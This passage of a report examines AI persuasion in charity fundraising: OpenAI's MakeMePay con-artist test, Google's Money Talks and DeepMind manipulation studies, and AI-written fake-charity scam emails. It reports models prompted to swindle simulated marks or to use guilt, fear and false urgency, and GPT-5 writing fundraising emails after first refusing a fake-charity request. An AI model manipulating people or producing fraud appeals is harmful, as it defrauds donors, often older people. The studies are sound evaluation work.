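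GPT-4.5 often asked for very little, saying that "even just $2 or $3" would help, which is an extreme version of the "even a penny will help" appeal. If every mark who paid had given $3, GPT-4.5 would have collected an average of $1.71 per conversation, while deep research averaged $21.

An earlier model, o1, got money about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and 11% afterwards, according to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?* So a low score can mean either that a model is bad at persuasion or that its developer has discouraged it from acting as a con artist.

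The score also depends on the mark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, a version of the test that works with any company's models, has three kinds. The standard mark is cautious, the "guarded" one is warned about deception and ordered never to pay, and the "generous" one is set up to give the money away as soon as possible. The same pitch from a con artist would look far more persuasive with the generous mark. The standard setting also runs only 20 conversations, so a score of 57% would have a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 79%.

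No person gives up any money in MakeMePay, and the test doesn't compare the model with a human con artist. Its results may be a useful warning about a model's behaviour, but a charity can't use them to predict how donors would respond. OpenAI said in the system card that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world influence also depends on how many people see a message and how often.

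### Google's test with a £20 bonus

*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a technical report on one of Google's models, describes a test the company ran called "Money Talks". Participants learned that they would receive a £20 bonus and could give part of it to charity. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate as much as possible. A comparison group decided how much to give without a chat.

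None of the models did significantly better than having no chatbot. Average gifts ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, each with a margin of error of about £1. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is therefore about £1.40, or 7% of the bonus. The test could easily have missed an effect as small as the 4.9 points in the first petition study, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the 21.3 points that Claude achieved for Save the Children in 2026.

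The change may be due to better models or to the size of the bonus. Claude raised an extra 21p from people who had £1. If it would also have raised about 21p from people who had £20, its effect would have been only about one percentage point, which Money Talks would not have detected. Charities need to know which explanation is closer to the truth, because a fifth of a large gift is worth much more than 21p.

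People seem to keep a larger share of a bonus when the bonus is larger. At Tilburg, people gave away 71% to 81% of ten cents. In the WWF experiment they gave 48% of £1.50, and in Money Talks 13% to 21% of £20. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the size of the bonus may not explain all of the decline. But a fundraiser who has seen only the ten-cent results would probably expect far too much from people with £20.

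Being pleasant to talk to did not clearly help the chatbot raise money either. In a separate test, Google asked people to chat with Gemma 2 as if catching up with an old friend, and 80% said they felt a personal connection and 83% called it a good listener. The donation test used a different conversation, so people may not have liked the model as much there. Still, this is another reason not to judge a fundraising chatbot by how much people enjoy talking to it.

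The *Gemma 2* report compares its models with people at persuading others of false facts, but not at raising money. Google had therefore built most of what it needed to compare AI with human fundraisers two years before the contest with canvassers, but it did not include human fundraisers.

### Manipulation and donations

By 2026, Google DeepMind had run a much larger set of tests. The nine studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered policy, finance and health. In the policy studies, participants talked with an AI or read cards that argued for one side. They could then donate some of a bonus, worth £3 in the UK, to a campaigning non-profit that shared their final view. The researchers had invented the non-profits and told participants so afterwards.

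The AI did better than the cards at changing views and at getting people to say they would sign a petition, but not detectably better at getting donations. This is consistent with the petition study. The AI wasn't trying to raise money in either study, so the results are weak evidence of how well it could do so if asked.

The studies offer better evidence on guilt than the Persuasion for Good conversations, because the researchers randomly chose which AIs to tell to manipulate people. Those AIs used guilt, fear, false urgency or a similar tactic in 30.3% of their replies, compared with 8.8% for AIs that only had a side to argue. In the policy studies, the extra manipulation made no significant difference to views, petitions or donations. The same may not be true of an appeal for a sick child, but the result gives charities little reason to think that pressure would raise more money.

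Results in the policy studies also differed by country. Americans were more likely to donate than British participants. Indians strengthened their existing views less often than others but were more willing to give money. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show differences in willingness to give, not in how well the AI persuades. They still support Caffier and colleagues' call for tests outside the US.

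### Two companies take different paths

OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework it uses to track severe risks (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The announcement again singles out politics and doesn't list asking for donations as a restricted use. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators instead of a core risk of its models.

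Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes it. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company bases its checks of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its newer tests. Google has also released the materials for running these tests, which a charity or university could adapt to compare models with human fundraisers.

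King distinguishes manipulation from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. Fundraising doesn't fit neatly into either category. A truthful appeal for bed nets asks donors to give up something for someone else's benefit, and it may well persuade them through emotion. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation, but a test that records only whether an AI got the money can't distinguish it from a con.

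### Fake charities

Dörr and colleagues warn that some of the features that help people do good on social media also help malicious actors. An AI that writes touching appeals is a good example, because fraudsters can use it too.

In 2025, Reuters reporters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older Americans who had volunteered for a study of emails (Carrier Management, 2025). One email introduced the "Silver Hearts Foundation", a fake charity that claimed to offer elderly people care and companionship. The email promised heartwarming stories about people the charity had helped.

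Twelve volunteers, about 11%, clicked a link in one of the test emails. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, but the report doesn't say whether any of those five were for a fake charity. The researchers took no money or bank details, so we also don't know how many of the 12 would have paid.

The 11% isn't directly comparable to the 5.8% success rate that Proofpoint, a security company, found for test scam emails sent to its clients' employees. Proofpoint's rate is per email, while Reuters counted people who each received several emails. If each volunteer got three emails and 12 people clicked once, the rate per email would be under 4%. The reporters had also picked the most convincing emails from several dozen. Because the test included no scams written by people, it shows that AI can write emails that fool some older people, but not that it does so better than a human fraudster.

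An earlier study led by Heiding did make that comparison, and found that ChatGPT's scam emails could be as effective as ones written by people at getting university students to click. Even if AI is no more persuasive than a fraudster, it can write far more emails at very little cost.

AI companies can't easily prevent this by having their models refuse. In a Reuters test, GPT-5 first declined to write emails for a fake charity but later produced three fundraising emails for a fictional non-profit. An honest appeal and a fraudulent one can use the same words, and a model usually can't tell from the request whether the charity exists. If it refused every request from an organisation it didn't recognise, it would turn away the small charities that most need help with their writing.

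Requiring labels on AI-written appeals wouldn't stop fraud, because someone willing to invent a charity is unlikely to disclose using AI. Honest charities would comply and might lose donations, while fraudulent appeals would have no label and so seem to be written by people. Donors would be safer checking that a charity is registered and giving through its official website than trying to tell whether AI wrote the email.
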